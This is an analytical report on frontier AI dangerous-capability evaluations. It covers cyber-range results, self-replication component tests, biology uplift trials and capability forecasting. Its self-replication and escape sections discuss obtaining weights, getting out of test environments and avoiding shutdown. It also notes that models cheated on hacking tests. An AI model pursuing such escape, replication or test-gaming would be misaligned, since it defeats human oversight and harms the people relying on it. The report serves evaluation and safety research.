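Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on The Last Ones under pass-or-fail scoring, the same as a model that failed at the first step. Evaluators avoid this by giving credit for milestones, which are recognisable stages towards the final goal. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), when models could rarely finish long tasks. Evaluators still use them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of The Last Ones that groups the 32 steps into 9 milestones and records which ones a model reaches. Each model gets five attempts, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

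Milestones give evaluators more information from each attempt. Even if a model never finishes the task, evaluators can see whether a larger token budget gets it further. AISI found that models kept making progress as their budgets increased, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A model that stops at step 16 on a small budget might therefore have got further with a larger one.

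When a model can complete only some steps of an attack, the danger depends on whether an attacker can do the rest. A model that completes 16 of 32 steps is therefore not half as dangerous as one that completes them all. It would make sense for evaluators to report which steps a model completed, as well as how many, and compare them with what the attacker in the threat model can already do.

Milestones also let evaluators test later parts of an attack separately, by starting a model halfway through as though it had already completed the first half. This would have been a good way to find out in April whether Mythos Preview could attack the industrial part of Cooling Tower. Testing each half separately also helps when success is rare. If a model completes the first half of a task in 20% of attempts, and the second half in 10% of the attempts that start there, it should complete the whole task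 in about 2%. Evaluators would need about 150 full attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success, but a few dozen attempts at each half would show that the whole task is possible. The estimate depends on a realistic halfway point, though, and evaluators may give the model a tidier situation than it would have created for itself.

Evaluators also need to check how a model reached a milestone. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

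### A network with no planned route

The Last Ones has a planned route to the goal, so its designers know the steps in advance. AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, has no such route. It simulates the network of a company doing commercially sensitive research, with separate sections for ordinary business, administration and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' only objective was to gain control of the research section.

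AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so this result is much stronger evidence of reliability than 3 or 6 successes in 10. A typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

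The models formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. Evaluators would probably not have predicted it from a list of separate skills, because they usually write such a list by working back from attacks they already understand. A test without a planned route can reveal abilities that nobody thought to list, but it has no fixed steps for which evaluators can give partial credit.

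Zero Energy is also a real case of a model avoiding a part the testers thought it would need. AISI intended the models to begin by breaking into machines on the edge of the network. A configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than planned, which let them skip that stage. Their success therefore doesn't show whether they could have completed the skipped stage. AISI plans to fix the mistake and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

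The result has other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. Some of the usual Windows protections were off, and the network was small and had no real users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's security, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the Centre also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards the result as a minimum, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

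### Testing the components of self-replication

Self-replication is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep those copies running. A realistic test of the whole ability could do harm, which makes testing its parts more attractive. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for early signs of this ability. Its four areas are obtaining a model's weights, getting a copy running on other computers, obtaining money or other resources, and keeping the copy running for a long time. AISI has built a separate test of whether AI agents can break out of the isolated environments in which evaluators run them.

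By December 2025, when it published its first report on trends in frontier AI, AISI had seen some early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the signs appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, and that none of the models behaved harmfully or spontaneously tried to use the capabilities. This is evidence that some of the parts existed, but not that a model could have combined them outside the laboratory, where it would have had to get past real security and avoid being shut down.

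Deciding which parts of self-replication are necessary is harder than listing them. A model acting alone needs computers to run on, but it might not need money if it could break into somebody else's. If a model has a human accomplice, the accomplice could steal the weights and rent the computers, so the model may not need to be able to do either. Inability to earn money is therefore weak evidence of safety. Inability to obtain a copy of the weights is stronger evidence, but only if nobody else can get them.

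A conclusion that relies on a model lacking one part of a capability can also go out of date quickly. A developer might once have argued that its models could not escape from a test environment, but it could hardly assume this of a leading model after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in is evidence about escape and hacking, but much less about self-replication as a whole, because the agents did not need to copy their own weights to cause harm.

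### Which conclusions the parts can support

Evaluators can reasonably clear a model of a dangerous capability because it lacks one part of it, provided they say which attacker, tools and other models they assume and why no other known route would work. The case is strongest when the model fails badly at something every known route requires. It is weak when the model is near the threshold, since more tries or a slightly better tool might be enough to cross it.

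High scores on every part don't prove that a model can carry out a whole attack, but they mean evaluators can no longer clear the model based on the parts and have good reason to test the whole. About a year passed between the first successes on AISI's expert-level puzzles and the first complete attack on The Last Ones, but the next gap could be shorter. Evaluators should also be wary of using the average score on the parts to estimate success on the whole. That estimate can be far too high if the model can't do one of the steps, and far too low if the model can retry or find an unexpected route.

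In cybersecurity, evaluators can check their list of parts by occasionally giving a model a whole network to attack, with no planned route. If the model succeeds without an ability they considered necessary, the list is wrong. They cannot run this check in biology, where they must rely much more on safer substitutes.

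## Do biological proxy tests predict help with real laboratory work?

Evaluators can't let anyone make a dangerous virus to find out whether a model helps. The work would usually be illegal, and an accident could cause the harm that evaluators are trying to prevent. Every biological test is therefore a proxy task, a safer task that needs similar skills to the harmful one. By 2025, models did better than most experts on several written proxy tasks, but in a large laboratory trial that summer, they gave novices little measurable help.

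### From written questions to laboratory work

Biological proxies differ in how close they come to the real task. The table runs from the most distant to the closest.

| Proxy | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, such as WMDP | Whether a model can pick out correct answers in fields that might interest people seeking weapons | Whether anyone could put the answers to use |
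| Research tasks, such as LAB-Bench | Reading papers and figures, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and protocols | Carrying out the experiments |
| Expert troubleshooting, such as the Virology Capabilities Test | Working out why an experiment failed | Noticing the failure, describing it and putting it right |
| Planning exercises | Whether a person with a model can write a workable plan | Whether that person could carry it out |
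| Laboratory work with harmless organisms | Whether a person with a model can do the steps by hand | Obtaining materials and a laboratory, and working with the dangerous organism |

A high score on multiple-choice questions like WMDP's is fairly weak evidence of danger, because the test supplies the question and the possible answers, while an attacker has to work out what to ask. Low scores used to help developers rule out danger, but models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks (METR, 2026).

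Experts still outperformed models on some research tasks in early 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory protocols, while experts scored 54%. Newer benchmarks use messier material. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, describes tasks built from the changes scientists made to published protocols to get them working in their own laboratories. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and GPT-5.6 scored 47.1%, but these scores are hard to interpret without knowing how scientists would do with the same information. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. Older benchmarks often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may be much clearer than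 what scientists usually see.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about practical problems in virology. For each one, the test-taker has to pick out every true statement from a list of 4 to 10. Random guessing would get a 4-statement question right one time in 16 and a 10-statement question right one time in 1,024, so even good scores look low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives an average score of 22% for experts. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on questions in their own specialities.

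The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and developers sometimes run only part of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam among the highest scorers, but only on the 107 questions that don't require an image. Reading an experimental result by eye is a large part of troubleshooting, so this subset is a more distant proxy than the full test. A related benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers laboratory methods for pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential use as weapons. Its subject matter is closer to the danger, but it still consists of written questions.

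In planning exercises, evaluators look at what a person produces with a model's help. In early 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students write answers about creating a biological threat, some using GPT-4 and others only the internet. With GPT-4, accuracy was higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same year, RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model, although some participants struggled with refusals. Later models seem to have helped more. In 2026, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a similar exercise with a model and 0.37 without, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

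### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest study of how much AI models help novices with written and computer-based biology tasks. The study had eight sets of tasks and used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

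Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, compared with 22% for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they went from 10% to 41%, while experts scored 31%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, so the study does not show how far experts with models would have outscored novices with models.

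The novices often did worse than the models did alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for example, novices with models scored 25%, experts 33% and the best model alone 49%. Novices who overrode correct answers, or never obtained them, evidently missed much of the help the models could have given.

Models did not improve novices' scores on one set of tasks, a long virology design exercise. Novices scored 58% with only the internet and 53% with models. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the published paper describing the underlying method, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, models may help on such tasks mainly by finding the right source, and would help an attacker who already has it less. The evidence for this is thin, because the human participants were missing part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

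The study has two other weaknesses. Ten people gave most of the written answers, and some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better than ordinary novices at getting help from them. Safeguards did not seem to make much difference, since about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### A trial with 153 novices

Before 2026, published laboratory tests of uplift were very small. In one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a basic procedure with bacteria, some using OpenAI's o1 and others only the internet. With so few people, only a very large effect would have shown up clearly.

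*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in summer 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

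Participants came to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was one of the funders and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

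The study had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. The virus was harmless, the bacteria were a standard laboratory strain, and participants never combined the tasks into a single project.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task. Some of the percentages are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

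| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

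Every interval includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups. The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without. The difference in success rates was statistically significant, but the researchers did not adjust for making several comparisons.

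Models also seemed to help people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 stages, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached that stage. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely repeat one another. Getting further could still matter, since the trial stopped after eight weeks and an attacker who got stuck later in the process might finish with a few more months of work.

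Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives an estimate of only about one person in each group completing them all. In fact, five people in one group and four in the other did. Participants could not start on the virus until they had grown cells, and some were probably better at laboratory work.

### What the interval allows

So few people completed the core sequence that chance could easily have decided which group came out ahead. Two more successes in the model group would have put it in front. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

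The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that a novice with an AI model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task without an AI model, the best estimate is that 28% would succeed with one, but anything from 15% to 52% is compatible with the trial. AI models could therefore have reduced the number of novices who could do the work, or more than doubled it.

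The pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help at least a little with a typical task, so "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift". The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the registered result. The same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

How reassuring this is depends on a developer's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. If that threshold is a fivefold increase in novices' success at a typical task, the developer could reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 fell short of it. The trial doesn't show whether they fell short of a doubling.

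### Why the written tests looked so much worse

On the computer-based tasks, models multiplied novices' odds of success by about 4.2. In the laboratory, they multiplied the odds by about 1.8 for growing cells and 1.7 for producing the virus, the two core tasks where models appeared to help. The two studies used many of the same models, so differences between models can't explain much of this gap.

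Many biologists would attribute this to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only through practice, but the evidence is mixed. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show what written instructions only describe. The results for individual tasks fit the explanation rather poorly. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices managed it without a model, and models helped most clearly with this task. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right pieces, which a model can do in text, but the model group did slightly worse at it.

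The models' mistakes seem to explain at least part of this. They often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, so although participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner, they got them right at about the same rate as the other group. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis of the participants' transcripts by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and RAND, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

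A model can outscore experts on a benchmark and still be unreliable. The best model in the study by Zhang and colleagues did better than experts on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, but still got about half of the questions wrong. Experts can often notice when they have made a mistake and try a different approach, whereas a novice may spend a week following bad advice without realising it.

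Novices may also have used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. In the computer-based study, models often did better alone than with a novice. However, laboratory participants who used models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, so encouraging people to use them more might not have helped. By the end of the trial, participants with models considered them less helpful than they had in week 2, while those without models had become more convinced that models would have helped.

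The small number of successes explains some of the apparent gap, but probably not all of it. Even the upper end of the pooled interval, 2.62, is below the 3.4-fold rise in accuracy on computer-based tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some laboratory tasks left little room for improvement. For instance, 78% of novices could measure liquids unaided, so even a perfect model could have raised that success rate only 1.3-fold. But the harder tasks left room for much more improvement than the models produced.

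The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence with the internet and 27% with models. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but they still suggest that evaluators should be careful about relying on specialists to identify bottlenecks.

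### Models since mid-2025

Models have improved a great deal since the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compared the advice in the 2025 transcripts with what 2026 models would have recommended, and found that the newer models were more accurate. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. If bad advice was a large part of why models didn't help with assembling DNA, the same trial with current models could well have a different result.

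Better advice on old problems is still a written proxy, though it is closer to real laboratory work because the problems came from real novices. It can't show whether those novices would have understood the advice or carried it out correctly. It also can't show what they would have asked next, since a better earlier answer would have changed the rest of the conversation.

Forecasters who had seen the trial's results expected only a small change. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. One of their earlier forecasts had just proved far too high, so they may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expected, though progress in the laboratory might not do the same.

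### Novices and skilled attackers

These findings could mean that question sets exaggerate the danger. They test whether a model can answer clear, expert-written questions, but leave out most of what makes laboratory work fail. The forecasters' views shifted somewhat in this direction. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% before the trial to 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. These estimates include outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

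On this reading, the trial may even have been too easy, because it supplied the laboratory, the materials and ready-made DNA pieces, and simplified some of the tasks. A novice who completed the core sequence would still be far from having a weapon.

The other reading is that a trial of novices is weak evidence about the people most likely to succeed. Somebody with a biology degree already has the manual skills, knows which questions to ask and can recognise many wrong answers. For that person, a model that gives expert advice half the time might be very useful. In OpenAI's 2024 exercise, biologists with doctorates gained more than students did, although the difference could have been chance. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5, working with a specialist company, made a standard method for joining pieces of DNA 79 times more efficient. This shows a model improving real laboratory work when skilled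 people carry out the experiments, but it is OpenAI's own claim about one step under favourable conditions, and it doesn't mean that a whole project would go 79 times faster.

The trial's conditions may also have held novices back. Participants could use the models only during sessions, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker would face none of these limits and could spend much longer than eight weeks on the work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

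These readings mostly concern different attackers, and both are probably right to some extent. For a lone novice, the laboratory trial is much better evidence than any question set, and it suggests that mid-2025 models added less danger than their scores implied. The trial is weak evidence about trained biologists, and high scores on troubleshooting questions deserve more weight in their case because they could supply much of what the questions leave out. Developers that have released models with precautionary safeguards because of such scores may therefore have overestimated what novices could do but still have been right to be cautious.

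A few more trials could narrow the disagreement considerably. The forecasters said that if a future trial found 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without, they would raise their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%. METR proposes running a trial about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model between trials. This would work only if a developer could tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

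Time and staffing are bigger obstacles to laboratory trials than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). But it took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Trials with skilled scientists would be harder still, because experts are more difficult to recruit than students, their work would need closer oversight, and nobody has yet settled how to measure success when the task is to produce something new.

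## Can tests of earlier or smaller models give warning in time?

A human trial that takes a year is little use if evaluators start it after models have reached the threshold. So evaluators look for early signs of a dangerous capability in smaller models, in checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and in the trend across past generations of models. These signs can suggest roughly when to expect a capability, but the forecasts are still too uncertain to replace tests of the finished model.

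Scaling laws are the main reason to hope that capabilities can be predicted. As developers train models with more computation and data, the models' average error in predicting text, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve. A developer can therefore train a few small models and predict the loss of a much larger one fairly well. But the loss does not directly show whether a model can carry out a particular task, such as a cyberattack.

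### The dispute over sudden emergence

In 2022, some abilities seemed to appear without warning as models got larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Scores for Google's LaMDA rose similarly at 68 billion.

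Experts could also misread the failures of smaller models. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on one test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type trained with about eight times as much computation, later beat chance. Evaluators could make the same mistake with a dangerous capability if they took repeated failures as a sign that models of this kind would never have it.

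Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to scoring. Tests often give credit only for a completely correct answer. As with the steps of an attack, the chances multiply. If a model has an independent chance *p* of getting each of L tokens right, its chance of getting them all right is only about pᴸ, so a steady rise in *p* can look like a sudden leap. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model rated the correct option as most likely.

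Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. They didn't think this explained all the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of those jumps also disappeared when the score reflected the probability the model gave to the correct option, but they did not claim that scoring caused every jump.

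Later work supports that caution. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent? (2025)* describes Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear only after the loss passes a threshold, even with continuous scoring. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)*, concludes that better scoring smooths some jumps but not all.

Evaluators have to worry about sudden jumps whichever explanation is right. An attacker usually needs the whole attack to work, so the danger can rise abruptly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. A smooth score gives evaluators something to measure before that happens.

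### One task scored two ways

Suppose five successive models attempt an attack that has ten independent steps and allows one try at each. Each model is ten percentage points more reliable per step than the model before it. Evaluators test each step separately and also give every model 20 attempts at the whole attack.

| Model | Average score on the steps | Chance of completing the whole attack | Chance of no success in 20 attempts |
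|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 out of 10 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 2 | 6 out of 10 | 0.6% | 89% |
| 3 | 7 out of 10 | 2.8% | 56% |
| 4 | 8 out of 10 | 11% | 10% |
| 5 | 9 out of 10 | 35% | Less than 0.1% |

Evaluators would have about an even chance of seeing no complete attack from any of the first three models. They would then see about two successes from the fourth and seven from the fifth, which could easily look like a sudden new ability. But the scores on the steps rise by one with each model, so a straight line through the first three scores predicts the other two.

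Real forecasts are harder, because steps are rarely independent and models don't improve by equal amounts. Still, the Frontier Model Forum says some developers have begun exploring tests with partial credit or tasks of increasing difficulty, which could give earlier signs of a capability.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Another way to get a signal from a model that cannot yet do a task is to train it further on that task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a 2024 study in which Snell and colleagues did this with small models. They predicted the emergence of abilities in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Under METR's template, a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a new full assessment, so a forecast with this range might cover the gap between two assessments.

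Simple extrapolation works less often. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A developer studying a new danger would not know in advance whether it was one of the predictable cases.

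*Neural Neural Scaling Laws (2026)* still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge. On some tasks, models get worse as they grow and then improve again. This pattern would be especially misleading in a safety test, because falling scores among small models would suggest that larger models would be less dangerous.

*Small-Scale Experiments (2026)* reports that models with the same perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to predict. A developer could therefore forecast its next model's perplexity and look at what existing models with that perplexity can do. This method could work well for a developer behind the frontier, but it is much less useful for the developer of the leading model, because no earlier model has reached the same perplexity. The method may also miss gains from later training or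 better tools.

Tests of checkpoints have similar problems. A benchmark may reveal little about an early version not yet trained to follow instructions, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it difficult to extrapolate from early checkpoints to the final model.

### Forecasts from past generations

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores from past models. The simplest fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores directly to release date or training computation. The others first predicted a model's general ability, then used that to predict its score. They measured general ability by combining results from several benchmarks or by Elo rating, which is based on how often people prefer a model's answers to other models' answers.

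The researchers tested each method on 38 existing models by fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method, which went from release date to combined benchmark results to the final score, had a typical (root mean square) error of 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo ratings instead of combined benchmark results gave an error of 9.5 points, and predicting directly from release dates gave 12.5. The worst method, which went from computation to Elo to the final score, had an error of 19.7 points. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be.

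Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how well AI agents would do. For each benchmark, they made one forecast for agents with simple prompts and tools and, where possible, another based on the best public results.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Expected date of a strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
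| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1, the expert baseline, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best setup. Intervals of three years for hacking and nearly eight for AI research are too wide to use for scheduling a full assessment. They could still be a reason for a developer to start building tests now, because their early ends are close.

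The forecasts depended more on how well researchers drew out a model's abilities (elicitation) than on the forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup, while the best public setup using the same model scored 62.2%. The forecasts for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, are closer together, probably because fewer people had worked on getting high scores on it, so the hacking forecast may have been too low. The researchers also left out recent gains from letting models use more computation when they answer, which was another reason to expect faster progress than they predicted.

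### A forecast within a training run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (July 2026), Howe tried to predict when a particular model would gain an ability during training. The ability was induction, a simple skill that consists of noticing that a sequence is repeating and copying what came next the first time. Before models gain this ability, they usually form an internal component that looks back at the previous token. Howe used the formation of that component as the warning sign.

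Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the steps needed to reach induction. Howe used 15 of the models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which contained the correct time for all 15 others. The training loss was as good as the alarm at predicting which models would learn induction first, but it gave only 50 steps' warning.

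Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on new models. The interval was right for 10 out of 10 models with a wider design and less repetitive training text, and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. A fixed interval could not cope with this, so Howe replaced it with a proportional one:

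time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36.

If the alarm came at step 5,000, the ability should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely around 5,950. This rule held for all 5 models in a further test at a new learning rate.

The alarm could also go off when it shouldn't. Howe trained 10 models on a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful in itself, but gave them no way to learn induction, and the alarm went off for all 10. Requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour, as well as the internal component, eliminated these false alarms. The same problem would arise with any precursory capability that many harmless models share.

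These experiments are careful, with predictions registered before each blind test, but they cover only one simple ability in tiny models. Howe lists use for frontier models as "not established". Nobody knows the internal precursors of most dangerous capabilities. A company also trains each frontier model only once, so it can't calibrate the forecast on dozens of copies, or easily check for false alarms using versions that cannot learn the ability. The timing may change whenever the company changes its training methods, and nobody knows why the ratio is about 1.19.

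### How large a safety buffer has to be

Without a reliable forecast, developers can set the alarm below the capability threshold. This margin is the safety buffer. If the length of task a model can manage doubles every D months, and evaluators test every T months, it grows between tests by a factor of

2^(T/D).

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4 months and tests are 6 months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. The alarm therefore has to be set at 1/2.8 of the threshold, or about 35%, which is about 3.5 hours for a 10-hour threshold. If it were set at 5 hours, a model that managed 4.9-hour tasks would not trigger it, and on this trend its successors would cross the threshold about two months before the next test.

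| Doubling time | Alarm level, testing every 3 months | Alarm level, testing every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 77% of the threshold | 59% |
| 4.7 months | 64% | 41% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% |
| 2 months | 35% | 13% |

These levels leave no time to respond. If a developer needs two months after a test to put safeguards in place, it has to allow for eight months of growth instead of six. With a 4-month doubling time, the alarm level then has to be 25% of the threshold.

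The same percentages do not work for success rates. Suppose the threshold in the ten-step example is a 10% chance of completing the whole attack, and evaluators set the alarm at 35% of that, or 3.5%. Model 3, at 2.8%, would not set it off, and model 4 would be over the threshold. An alarm set at an average of 7 steps out of 10 would have gone off for model 3. In biology, evaluators do not even have a measured trend in how much models help novices in the laboratory, so any buffer there depends mainly on judgement.

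A large buffer also causes more false alarms. If the alarm sounds at 13% of the threshold, a developer may have to examine models that are three doublings away from being dangerous. Developers can use a smaller buffer if they test more often, which is much easier with automated tests than with human trials.

### The record in cybersecurity

The calculation depends on the doubling time, which evaluators have had trouble estimating. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tracks the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

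Suppose an evaluator who tested every six months had used the November estimate to set a buffer, which would have put the alarm at 59% of the threshold. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, new models would have reached the threshold three and a half months after a model tested just below the alarm, and would have been 44% over it by the next test. The two models that beat the faster trend would have made the delay in detecting this longer.

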